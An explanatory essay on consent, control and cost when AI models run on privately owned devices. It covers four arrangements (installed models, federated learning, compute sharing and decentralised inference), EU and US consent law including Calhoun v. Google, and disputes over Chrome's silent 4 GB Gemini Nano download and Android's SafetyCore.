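# Consent and control when AI runs on users' own devices

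## Four ways AI work comes to run on a private device

Most people use AI that runs in a company's data centre, but AI work also runs on privately owned phones, laptops and gaming PCs. Sometimes this work serves the device's owner, as when a phone summarises their messages. It can also serve a company that wants to improve its software, or a stranger who has paid for an answer to a prompt. Owners do not always know that the work is going on.

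An AI model that writes text is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has the file and a machine with enough memory can run the model. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. A phone can run inference on a small model, but training a leading model takes a data centre. Whoever trained a model is its model developer. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and models released this way are said to have open weights.

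Companies have a financial reason to move inference onto private devices. A company that answers prompts on its own servers pays for chips and power with every request. If its program runs the model on the customer's laptop, the customer has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity. *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for cheap language tutoring on home computers, puts the electricity at about one cent an hour for a laptop drawing 60 watts. That is little for one person, but the company's savings add up across many customers. If ten million customers each ran a model for an hour a day at that rate, they would together pay about $100,000 a day.

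Edge0 (2026), which publishes a model for laptops, says owners also benefit because they pay no cloud fees, can keep their data on the computer and can use core functions offline. A local model avoids the round trip over the network, though a slow processor can take longer to produce an answer than that trip would have taken.

### The four arrangements

The most familiar arrangement is a model that comes with other software, which engineers call an on-device model. The company that ships and updates a program puts the model's weights on the device, and the program runs the model when the owner uses a feature that needs it. The owner supplies the input and gets the output. Google's Chrome browser does this with a small model called Gemini Nano, and phone makers do it to summarize calls, suggest replies and sort notifications.

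Federated learning uses the device for training instead. Many devices improve one shared model by sending back changes to it, while the raw data stay on each device. The standard example is a phone keyboard, such as Google's Gboard, that learns to predict the next word better. The keyboard maker's server acts as coordinator, assigning work to devices and collecting the results. It picks some phones that are idle and have enough battery, and sends each the current model. Each phone trains its copy briefly on what its owner has typed and returns the resulting change in the weights. The coordinator averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round with other phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical sizes of 50 to 5,000 devices in a round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.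 It puts expected dropout at 5% or more of the devices in any round, for instance because the battery runs low or the owner picks up the phone.

Compute sharing means using a device's processor, power or connection for someone other than its owner, and it often comes bundled with something else. For example, a free game's installer may add a second program. While the player is asleep, that program rents out the computer's processor to a customer who wants images generated, or its internet connection to a firm collecting web pages to train a model. An owner whose device does AI work for other people is called a host, and one who got the program with a game may not know they are a host.

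People also become hosts on purpose. In a decentralised inference network, a coordinator receives prompts from requesters (the people or companies who want answers) and sends each one to a machine owned by one of many separate hosts. That machine runs the model and returns the output. Someone with a powerful desktop might join to earn money overnight. A Mac owner might sign up with Darkbloom, which sends encrypted prompts to idle Macs and charges requesters about half the usual price.

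| Arrangement | Whose input does the device process? | Who benefits? | Who pays for power and storage? | Who can see the work? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model installed by a software maker | The owner's | The owner, who gets the feature; the software maker, which saves on servers | The owner | The owner; the software maker too, if the program reports back | The owner, by switching off the feature or removing the program; the software maker, by update |
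| Federated learning | The owner's | The software maker and everyone who uses the improved model | The owner | The coordinator sees changes to the model, singly or combined, but no raw data | The software maker; the owner, where there is a setting for it |
| Bundled compute sharing | A paying customer's | The customer; the software maker, which sells the capacity; the host, who gets free software | The host | The customer and often the coordinator; the host rarely has a view of it | The coordinator; the host, after finding the program |
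| Decentralised inference network | A requester's | The requester, through a lower price; the host, through payment | The host | The requester; the host too, unless the design prevents it | The host, on one machine; the coordinator, across the network |

The owner pays for the electricity in every row, but the rows have little else in common. A person may be content to have their phone summarise their own messages without consenting to it processing a stranger's prompts. A software maker can also move a device from one row to another without changing the hardware, so the rows are less distinct than they look in the table.

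### Owning a device and controlling it

A laptop's owner has the legal right to sell it, lend it or leave it unused. In practice, control belongs to whoever decides which programs run on the laptop and which model those programs use. Because most software updates itself, the owner doesn't always make those decisions.

Avent and colleagues describe how a new model usually reaches people's phones. The software maker checks it by hand, then tries it on some devices and compares the results with those from devices still running the previous version. The maker widens the release in stages so that it can withdraw a model that works badly before many people receive it. Two people with identical phones may therefore be running different models at the same time, without either having chosen which one. An update can also bring a larger model, a training task, or a program that does work for strangers.

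Updates let a software maker repair a faulty model overnight, even on machines whose owners would never have got round to it. But they also mean that an owner's agreement at installation covers a program that may do something different a year later. The owner can still switch off the device or remove the program, but that may mean losing the browser or keyboard along with the model.

A device's owner has the most control when they download open weights and run them with a program that does not update itself. No company can then change the file or take it back, and nobody but the owner can correct a mistake.

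### What a private device can run in late 2026

A device's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The size of a model file in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 54 GB, more memory than most home computers have. Developers therefore compress models by rounding each weight to about 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This shrinks the same model to about 13.5 GB in theory and 15 to 17 GB in practice. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that quantisation usually lowers a model's score by one to three points on a quality index where the best models then scored around 60.

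Phones have the least room for a model because the operating system, apps and model all share one pool of memory. According to *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), even models with 4 to 8 billion weights often need a high-end device or heavy compression. For *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and its partner Liquid AI tried 41 compressed models on an iPhone 17 Pro, and 33 ran. One of the two top scorers, with about 2.6 billion weights, took 8 seconds on a standard prompt and used 2.3 GB of memory. Two models with 9 billion weights scored slightly lower, took more than 25 seconds and used 6.9 of the phone's 12 GB. The better phone models follow instructions, call other programs and solve most problems on a test of competition mathematics, but models of this size rarely finish long tasks with many steps.

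Laptops vary widely in what they can run. *LLMersion* found new machines with 16 GB of memory for about $227, enough for a model with 1 to 4 billion weights. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports a test of a 27-billion-weight model on two ordinary PCs. Their graphics cards were too small to hold the model, so it ran on the main processors, producing 2.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on the better machine and 0.6 on the other. A 300-word answer (some 400 tokens) would take about three minutes on the first PC and twelve on the second, which is acceptable for a job left running overnight but too slow for conversation. At the expensive end, Edge0 reports that its 145-billion-weight model needs 29 GB on a compatible laptop and produces more than 80 tokens a second.

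The best models that can run on private hardware have improved quickly, even where the hardware has not improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' composite of many tests. The leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026).

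A gap in points is hard to picture, so researchers often convert it into the time since the best model anywhere had the same score. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a model running on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The models behind that estimate are now well out of date. In data from May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January at four months, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a lag of 93 days on 3 December. Both figures cover models of any size, and the largest are far too big for household hardware. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion weights and would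 take up about 550 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

The lag for models small enough to run at home has to be calculated. Raschka uses the Progress Index, a scale on which Artificial Analysis compares models across time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 in early December. The best open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion weights, a size for good laptops and gaming PCs, score 300 in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. At 4 billion weights or fewer, which suits a phone, the best score is 242 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. A closed model had already reached 323 by 177 days before Raschka's count, so a model at 300 is at least that far behind, and probably further. Phone models are further behind still. Differences of a few points mean little here, because one model scores 299 in the current table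 and scored 306 in an earlier one, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

A lag of six months or more is a wide gap on demanding work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the Intelligence Index in October, with new tasks and mostly private test material, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. The earlier gap was evidently small partly because of the choice of tests, which fits Epoch AI's warning. The leader scored 58 on the new version. Inkling 2 Mini, one of the two models at 300 on the Progress Index, scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis. MiniCPM5, a 15-billion-weight model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, scored 11 in results that Artificial Analysis published on 2 December 2026. That was the record for open-weight models that use fewer than 4 billion weights at a time.

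In December 2026, a private device is a poor substitute for the best AI services on long research or programming jobs, but it is good enough for many other tasks, such as drafting letters, summarising documents and writing short programs. It can do this work for its owner or for a stranger in another country. Each of the four arrangements raises three questions: what the owner must agree to before the work begins, who is responsible if the output does harm, and who can see or stop the work once it is running on thousands of machines with different owners.

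## What makes a user's consent valid

Consent lets other people do things that would otherwise be wrong, such as entering someone's home. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues that people create rights for others by consenting, much as they create obligations for themselves by promising. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes her line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

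Using someone's property without their consent can wrong them even if it does no damage. Someone who stores boxes in a neighbour's empty shed without asking has wronged the neighbour, even if the boxes leave no mark. Similarly, a company that runs its jobs on an idle laptop without asking can't justify doing so just by showing that the jobs do the owner almost no harm.

*Online consent* (Chomanski and Lauwaert, 2023) lists the three conditions philosophers usually set for valid consent: the person must be competent to decide, must decide freely, and must know enough about what they are agreeing to. Philosophers disagree about how much is enough, and about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person communicates. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a reference site, favours communication, partly because it would be odd to say that you consented to an operation but told nobody. That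 view suits software, since a company can't read an owner's mind and needs to know that it has permission before it starts, but the owner must still have some understanding of what they are agreeing to.

Companies often treat notice, acquiescence or a failure to opt out as consent. A software maker that publishes a description of what its program does has given notice, which the owner may never see. An owner who hears the fan at night, suspects a background task and does nothing has acquiesced, perhaps because they don't know how to stop it. An owner who never opens the settings page has failed to opt out. Solove argues that such inaction shows only inertia and inattention. That seems right, because an owner who approves of a task and one who has never heard of it both leave the setting unchanged.

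### The legal tests in the EU and the US

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one of the strictest definitions of consent in privacy law. Under Article 4(11), consent is a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Suppose a keyboard maker wants to train a shared model on what people type. A pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, because leaving it ticked is not an affirmative action. One tap can't cover both personalizing suggestions on the phone and training the shared model, because each purpose needs its own consent. And if the keyboard refuses to work for anyone who declines training, their consent is hardly free. *Consent as Friction* (Guggenberger, 2024) discusses a case between Meta and the German competition authority in which the EU's Court of Justice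 ruled against take-it-or-leave-it data terms in July 2023.

Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company does not have to prove that the person understood the terms. Withdrawing must also be as easy as agreeing, so a keyboard maker that signs people up with one tap can't make them delete the keyboard to withdraw. Withdrawal stops future processing but does not make past processing unlawful.

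The GDPR protects personal data, so it gives a device's owner little help against a computing job that uses their electricity but not their personal data. Consent is also only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. The others include performing a contract and pursuing a company's legitimate interests, so processing can be lawful without the user's consent.

Most US privacy law starts from notice. A company publishes its practices, and the law treats people who keep using the service, or who don't opt out, as having consented. But a company that uses consent as a defence in court has to prove that users consented, as Google found in a dispute over its Chrome browser.

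Six people who used Chrome without syncing it to a Google account sued the company for collecting their data. Google had told users in its Chrome privacy notice that the personal information Chrome stores would not go to Google unless they turned on sync. But it had disclosed the collection in its general privacy policy, which they had also accepted. The trial judge found that nearly all of the collection was "browser-agnostic", meaning that Google received the same data whichever browser a person used. The judge therefore applied the general policy and ruled for Google.

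The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* in August 2024. It held that consent depends on what a "reasonable user" would understand from the company's disclosures, meaning an ordinary member of the public without the skills of an engineer or a business lawyer. Consent may be express or implied, but it must be actual, and it covers only "the particular conduct, or substantially the same conduct". If a user could plausibly read the disclosures as not covering the conduct, the company has not shown consent.

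The judges sent the case back for a trial on whether Google had users' consent. They also distinguished earlier cases in which a general policy had been enough because the company had promised nothing to the contrary, so a software maker that discloses a practice plainly and consistently is safer than Google was. The plaintiffs have since failed to turn the case into a class action and continued with individual claims, so a win would now bring damages only to the people who sued. By early June 2026, a judge had largely refused Google's request to dismiss several of these claims, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*.

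### Four things an owner can agree to

Consent to "AI on my device" is too vague to meet either test because the phrase covers four separate permissions. An owner can let a company store things such as model weights on the device, use the owner's data, or use the device's power and internet connection. The owner can also agree to be associated with the device's outputs, as the person whose machine and internet address produced them.

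The law makes similar distinctions. In the EU, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers storage on a device, and the GDPR covers personal data. Disputes about power and bandwidth look more like property disputes, as when Android users sued Google over the mobile data their phones used in the background.

People have good reasons to grant one of these permissions and refuse another. Someone with a terabyte free may be willing to store a model but not want it to learn from their messages. A translator who has promised clients confidentiality may lend out a processor all night, as long as no program opens a client's file. Someone who donates spare computing power to medical research may be appalled to learn that their machine has been writing election propaganda, although it used no more electricity. Someone willing to run strangers' jobs may still object to a file that permanently fills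 a tenth of the disk.

Consent to one thing also covers whatever that thing requires, but a company that wants more has to ask for it. An owner who asks a stored model a question has also allowed it to use some power, since it can't answer without any. But a model can be stored on the disk without reading anyone's messages, and it can read messages to suggest replies without sending anything to its maker, so each of these needs separate consent.

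### One laptop, four jobs

A laptop that draws an extra 30 watts while running a model uses half a cent of electricity an hour at the price used in *LLMersion*, or about $15 a year if it runs eight hours a night. The laptop could be doing any of four jobs, and the owner could not tell which from the fan noise or the battery icon.

If the model is answering a question from the laptop's owner, the owner has asked for the computation and is waiting for the result, so there is little left to tell them. They should know how much space the model takes up and whether the question or the answer leaves the laptop.

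If the laptop is training a shared model, it uses the owner's documents to improve a product for other people. The owner did not request anything at that moment, and something derived from their documents will leave the machine. They therefore need to know which documents the program learns from, what it sends and to whom, and what the finished model is for. They also need to know that if they withdraw, they can drop out of future rounds, but the coordinator will already have averaged the changes their laptop sent earlier into the model.

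Now suppose the laptop is serving a stranger's request, which the owner could read if they looked. The owner is now a host for other people's work, even though the job uses none of their data and so may seem more innocent than training. They need to know that the laptop is working for strangers, what kinds of request the coordinator accepts, who earns money from the work, and whether any traffic goes out under their internet address. They also need to know what they must not do with the stranger's private text on their machine. A host who can read the requests can at least check them, and leave if they dislike what they find.

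Encrypting a stranger's request protects the stranger, but the host can no longer approve or reject particular requests and has to agree to a whole category in advance. The host must be told that they won't be able to see the requests, what the coordinator forbids, whether anyone can enforce the ban, and what happens if the police trace an unlawful output to their address. Permission this broad should probably expire, as it does under the US Video Privacy Protection Act. Solove explains that one consent under the Act can cover the disclosure of everything a person watches, but only for two years.

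In *Calhoun*, the Ninth Circuit held that it didn't matter whether Google's data collection was technically identical across browsers, because ordinary users don't understand their choices in those terms. The trial judge had treated that similarity as decisive and ruled for Google. A software maker might make a similar argument about AI: the laptop multiplies numbers at 30 watts whatever the job, so permission for one job is permission for "substantially the same conduct". But users don't think of a laptop's work as arithmetic either, and most people would see a large difference between asking their own computer a question and renting it to a stranger. No court has applied *Calhoun* to borrowed processors in this way, but its reasoning easily extends to them.

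### Does installing a program amount to consent?

A software maker could also claim that it has no need to ask, because the owner chose to install the program. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who installs software accepts its ordinary components.
2. An AI model or a background task is an ordinary component.
3. So someone who installs the software has consented to the model or the task.

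The argument has some appeal. People don't expect a word processor to ask permission for its spelling dictionary, and if a program asked about every file, they would learn to click without reading. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, has warned that people who face many consent requests a day stop reading them.

People who install software plausibly accept the components they would expect to find in a program of that kind. An engineer may call models and background tasks ordinary because many programs contain them, but owners often wouldn't expect them. If being common were enough for consent, companies could give themselves permission for any practice by all adopting it at once.

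A translation app that comes with a translation model passes on either reading, since the owner wanted the app for translating. A free game that rents out the player's processor fails on the owner's reading, even if many other games do the same. Harder cases fall between these, such as a browser that downloads a general-purpose model for features the owner may never use.

Even when the model is an ordinary component, the argument only justifies having it on the device. It doesn't justify training the model on the owner's messages, using it to answer strangers, or adding a new task in a later update. An owner who has agreed to automatic updates has agreed only to repairs and improvements to the program they chose.

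The maker also cannot establish consent by describing the task in its licence agreement. Solove cites research by Yannis Bakos and two colleagues, who found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part. He also cites a 2005 study of spyware led by Nathan Good, in which people who learned what they had agreed to often regretted it. Many owners did not install the program themselves, because it came with the phone.

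The argument from installation works for a model that serves the feature people wanted, runs locally and sends nothing off the device. The maker is justified in such a case because the owner would expect the model, and the installation is only evidence of that expectation.

### Is asking enough?

Many privacy scholars doubt that it would help to ask owners clearly and separately for each permission. Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that US law has come to rely more on consent even as doubts about its moral force have grown. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) calls in *Informed Consent* for rethinking policymakers' heavy reliance on consent to protect privacy online.

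*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) describes how people can appear to consent but do so unwittingly, under pressure, or without the capacity to decide. Richards and Hartzog think consent is most reliable when people have to choose rarely, can easily imagine the harm, and have a reason to take the choice seriously. Someone who signs up to earn money as a host meets that standard fairly well, because they make one deliberate decision and the prospect of payment gives them some reason to read the terms. Consent given by clicking through a game's installer is less reliable, because the person has seen hundreds of similar screens and few people can picture what might go wrong when a stranger's prompt runs on their PC.

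Solove is more pessimistic and argues that most privacy consent is a fiction. He cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take about 200 hours a year. He thinks asking people to opt in is better than presuming their consent, but it produces so many requests that people agree just to make the boxes go away. Opt-in consent may even do harm, because a company with a recorded yes feels entitled to do more with the data.

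Ma and colleagues tested whether better screens would help. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted a learning app, showed them its privacy policy in one of six designs, and gave them a six-question quiz with a pass mark of five. The most successful design followed the policy with seven slides explaining the main terms, each shown for at least five seconds. Even with this design, only 41.7% of parents passed at the first attempt, and the advantage over plain text was not statistically significant. In the three groups where parents could agree whatever their score, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz still consented.

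Some of these parents may have understood the terms when they agreed, because the researchers had shown them the correct answers before they chose. That last figure therefore does not show that nearly all of them agreed in ignorance. The app also looked harmless and was part of an experiment. Still, the result shows that a click is weak evidence of understanding, since parents who passed the quiz and parents who failed it could leave the same record.

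Chomanski and Lauwaert give the most direct defence of uninformed consent, borrowing from medical ethics the idea of a right not to know. A patient may tell a surgeon to go ahead and spare them the details, and the surgeon who does so wrongs nobody. In the same way, someone who clicks "accept" without opening the privacy policy has chosen to use their time for something else. That choice can be reasonable, because gathering information takes time and effort. Such people are also not wholly ignorant of data collection. Chomanski and Lauwaert cite surveys in which 91% of Americans thought companies tracked at least some of what they did online, and 89% of respondents knew that Google collected personal information about them.

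This is a good defence of not reading the terms for a spelling model, but it is much weaker for hosts. People can decline the details of a practice only if they know roughly what the practice is, and nothing in those surveys suggests that people who install a free game expect it to sell their processor time. Chomanski and Lauwaert also accept that the right can be overridden when ignorance could seriously harm others, and they assume that agreeing to a privacy policy seldom carries this risk. That assumption is less safe for a host, whose machine handles other people's private text and may produce outputs that affect third parties. Chomanski and Lauwaert defend consent only against the charge that it is uninformed, and do not address whether people are free to refuse.

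In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) take nearly the opposite view. They agree that present-day consent is an illusion, but would save it by requiring "demonstrably informed consent". The company that writes the terms would have to produce reliable evidence that each person understood the important ones. They argue that this is affordable because employers already use similar checks in online ethics training. The experiment by Ma and colleagues, who include Frischmann and Rajtmajer, tested the approach and offers some support for it. Of the parents who had to review the policy and retake the quiz, 66.4% improved their score.

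The two defences conflict over the quiz. Chomanski and Lauwaert suggest that forcing customers to answer comprehension questions before they can agree might violate the right not to know. They have a point about features that affect only the owner, and a compulsory quiz about a spelling model would be absurd. The objection is much weaker when the owner is about to become a host, because hosting is a rare decision that can affect other people, and nobody needs to host in order to use a computer. A few questions about who will use the machine, and for what, seem a small burden.

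### What the sceptics would put in its place

Few of the critics want to abolish consent. Richards and Hartzog reject it only where it is defective, and would rely more on rules that make companies trustworthy. Solove fears that a state that decided every use of data in advance would be intolerably controlling, and notes that some people are glad to trade their data for a discount. *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law* (Bougiakiotis, 2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it, an objection that would apply even if everyone read and understood every notice.

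Solove proposes letting doubtful consent count, but for much less. A click would give a company a weak and limited licence, provided that the company obtains consent by fair means suited to the risk, does not defeat people's reasonable expectations, puts their interests before its own, and does not expose them or society to unreasonable risk. In one of his examples, a company wants to train AI on its users' data. It could not get permission by adding a sentence to its privacy notice if users would not reasonably expect that use, even if they had clicked to accept the notice.

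Solove's argument covers only personal data, but it extends to processors and power, because owners are no better at reading terms about those. A software maker with a duty of loyalty could not sell a customer's idle processor time just because the customer had clicked "agree". The deal would have to be good for the customer after weighing electricity and wear against what they got in return. Solove would also accept opt-outs where the risk is low, require an opt-in where it is greater, and add warnings or enforced delays where it is high. On a laptop, this could mean that a small model for the owner's use may come switched on, that training on the owner's documents must start switched off, and that no installer may enable work for strangers by default, whatever its terms say.

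Such rules spare people a lot of reading. In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, Corren (2023) argues that regulators should count the burden that consent places on individuals, just as they count the cost of regulation to firms. In *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, Lemley supports a plan by Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and two co-authors to move consumer protection beyond notice and consent. But these duties depend on enforcement. A company will make the first judgement about what is reasonable or loyal, and Solove warns that it will comply only in form unless courts and regulators check.

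Such duties suit some of the four permissions better than others. A regulator can decide whether a download is too large, a payment too small or a use of data too surprising, because most owners want roughly the same things on these matters. But hosts disagree about association. Some would gladly run a model that writes gambling adverts or military software, while others would find it intolerable however much they were paid. No general rule can settle this for them, so the coordinator still has to ask each host.

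## Consent to having a model installed

A software maker that installs a model for the owner's own use needs less from the owner than a company in any of the other three arrangements. It needs disk space, and some power when the model runs. In May 2026, many people learned that Google's Chrome browser had been downloading a model of about 4 GB without telling them, and a public dispute began over whether a software maker must ask permission to use even these resources.

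### What Hanff found in Chrome

Chrome stores the weights of its Gemini Nano model in a file named weights.bin. Windows users had complained about the file for over a year, often after noticing their disks filling up. *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post by the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff on the blog That Privacy Guy, gives firmer evidence from a Mac.

On 23 April 2026 Hanff created a new Chrome profile, the folder in which Chrome keeps one user's settings and data, for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. A script opened each site, waited five minutes and closed the browser. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse, so nobody had used an AI feature or opened the settings page. Six days later Hanff was clearing up old files and noticed that the profile contained 4 GB of model weights. Four kinds of record showed how they had got there:

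- The Mac's operating system logs every file that a program creates, moves or deletes, and Chrome can't edit that log. Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moved the finished file into place at 16:53:22, which is 14 minutes and 28 seconds later.
- Chrome's own data for the profile listed the same version of the model and one attempt to check that it worked. They also included the computer's graphics memory, which Chrome had measured to decide whether the machine could run the model.
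- Chrome's list of active features included one for downloading the model in the background. The same rollout switched on the part of the settings page that deals with on-device AI.
- The log of Google's update program showed that a 7 MB control file for the model had arrived on 20 April, before the profile existed.

These records are good evidence that Chrome downloaded the model without anyone requesting it. They come from one computer, so they can't show how many others received it, and Google has not published a number. A reporter for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found the file on one Mac but not on another or on a colleague's laptop. On the reporter's personal laptop, the file appeared shortly after an update to Chrome 148.

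Hanff slightly overstates his case when he writes that the download starts before the owner has any setting to refuse it. His records show only that the setting and the download arrive in the same rollout. The difference is small for most owners, because to refuse in time they would have to find a new, unannounced setting before Chrome was next idle.

Chrome downloaded the model again after users deleted the file. Hanff cites several reports of this on Windows, and Engadget's reporter saw the file return within minutes on a Mac.

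Chrome's address bar also has a button marked "AI Mode", which sends whatever the owner types to Google's servers and doesn't use the downloaded model. That model is used for less visible features, such as help with writing, page summaries and suggestions for grouping tabs. Hanff argues that the button misleads people, since anyone who knows about the model on their disk will assume that AI Mode uses it. Few people can have made that mistake while hardly anyone knew about the file. But the arrangement weakens the case that the download protects privacy, because the AI feature that owners are most likely to click doesn't run on the downloaded model.

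### Google's reply

Google told Engadget that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024. The company said the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a device runs low on resources. In February 2026, Google began rolling out a switch, under "System" in Chrome's settings, that deletes the model and stops further downloads. Chrome's experimental edition already had the switch in January, according to ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection*.

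Hanff's original post did not mention this switch, so it overstated how hard the model was to remove. The only ways it listed to keep the model off were enterprise tools, Chrome's hidden page of experimental options and removing the browser. When Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, pointed out publicly that users could opt out, Hanff replied on That Privacy Guy that the law requires an opt-in.

The switch mostly resolves the complaint that owners couldn't get rid of the model, although Malwarebytes' *Google Chrome's silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026) mentions users who saw the files return after browser updates. It doesn't resolve the complaint that Google installed the model without asking them. The switch helps only owners who know about the model, and Google had been shipping the model for more than a year before the switch began to appear.

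Google has since explained the download better. *Google révèle discrètement la vérité sur les téléchargements de l'IA embarquée* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that the company rewrote its help page between 29 July and 1 August and added four sections. Chrome now downloads the model only if the computer is powerful enough, has about 20 GB of free space and is on an unmetered connection. Google also warns on the page that deleting the files by hand won't stop Chrome from downloading them again (Android Authority, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, 2026). Owners would want to know this when deciding whether to accept the model, but people rarely visit a help page about a file they have never heard of.

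Google also changed the description beside the switch. In Chrome 147, it said that the models run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Google removed those words in Chrome 148, and heise online confirmed the change on a Mac in its office (*Chrome*). On That Privacy Guy, Hanff sees only three plausible reasons: the promise had been false, it was about to become false, or Google's lawyers no longer wanted to defend it.

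heise online found the purpose unclear but suggested another possibility, that Google was preparing to let websites use the model. That would explain the change without any secret collection. If a Google website ran the model and sent the result back to its own server, the data would reach Google even though the model had run locally. The old sentence would then have promised too much.

Whatever the reason for the change, owners who left the switch on because of that sentence agreed to less than the new text describes. A specific promise about Chrome had already counted against Google in *Calhoun*. A company that withdraws such a promise should tell the people who may have relied on it.

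### Websites that use the owner's model

The developer tools in Google's statement let a website run the model on a visitor's computer. A news site might use it to summarise an article without paying to do so on a server. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, reports that any website with a secure connection can run the model, and that Chrome does not ask the owner's permission, show that the model is in use, or limit how often the site may run it.

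An installed model comes closer to compute sharing when websites can use it. A visitor who reads a summary the model produces benefits from the work, but a site could in principle have the model process text that is of no use to the visitor. The device owner's permission for Google to store a writing assistant doesn't cover that.

Websites may also learn a little about a computer's hardware and settings by checking whether Chrome has the model ready. Combined with other details, such as the screen size and installed fonts, this can help them tell visitors apart, a practice known as fingerprinting. In October, Hanff (2026) reported that around 30% of 100 leading English-language content sites were using Chrome's AI interface for fingerprinting, Google's advertising profiles, or both. His short post doesn't list the sites or explain how he classified them, so someone else needs to check the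 figure.

### What the download costs

The model, at 4 GB, takes up much more space than the browser itself. On the Mac that Android Authority checked, Chrome used about 1.5 GB with on-device AI switched off. The extra 4 GB matters little on a large disk but can be a nuisance on a laptop with 128 GB. Hanff and Malwarebytes also worried about people who pay for data by the gigabyte. Google requires an unmetered connection for the download, which protects these people as long as the computer detects that their connection is metered. It may not do so when someone shares a phone's connection.

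Hanff also estimated the carbon emissions from delivering the model. He multiplied 4 GB by 0.06 kWh of electricity per gigabyte, a figure from a 2018 paper on online advertising, and got 0.24 kWh per download. At 0.25 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, each download causes 0.06 kg of emissions. This comes to 6,000 tonnes for 100 million devices and 60,000 tonnes for a billion.

Hanff's multiplication is right, but he makes clear that the device numbers are illustrative. His comparison with cars doesn't match his own sources. He equates 6,000 tonnes with the annual emissions of 1,300 cars, or about 4.6 tonnes each, but a footnote gives 1.3 tonnes per car. At that rate, 6,000 tonnes would equal the annual emissions of about 4,600 cars.

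The weakest number is the 0.06 kWh per gigabyte. It is an average, calculated by dividing a network's total electricity use by the data it carries. But routers and modems draw almost as much power when idle as when busy, so one more download uses much less extra electricity than the average suggests. Energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet criticised this use of averages in 2021. The average also falls as the same equipment carries more traffic. Joshua Aslan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that it had halved about every two years since 2000 on fixed-line networks. If that trend had continued for eight more years, Hanff's range would shrink to roughly 400 to 4,000 tonnes.

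Averages are less misleading when traffic growth forces network operators to buy new equipment, and repeatedly pushing a large file to a billion machines would contribute to that. Hanff's estimate also leaves out later versions of the model and the power it uses when it runs. But 0.24 kWh is what a 60-watt laptop uses in four hours, so an owner has little reason to refuse the model on these grounds, and asking each owner would be an odd way to control the total. Requiring Google to publish the figure, which Hanff also proposes, makes more sense.

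### SafetyCore on Android phones

Google had already faced a similar dispute over phones. In October 2024 it announced that its Messages app would be able to blur images that might contain nudity. A component called Android System SafetyCore classifies the images on the phone. Google delivered it in a system update from late 2024, without a prompt or a home screen icon, and many owners did not find it in their list of apps until early 2025.

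Some of them feared that Google had begun to search their photos. Google said that SafetyCore classifies content only when an app asks it to, through a feature that the user can turn on or off. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that competes with Google's, agreed that the component did not report what it found to Google, though they regretted that its code and models were closed. (Scanning messages on the device in order to report them is a separate controversy.)

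Adults had to turn on SafetyCore's image warnings themselves, so they could choose whether to use the model, though not whether to store it. Chrome's AI features, by contrast, were on by default, as were SafetyCore's warnings on children's accounts. In both cases, Google installed the software without explaining it to owners at the time. This led to worry about SafetyCore, because people who find an unexplained component that can classify their photos cannot easily tell that it is harmless.

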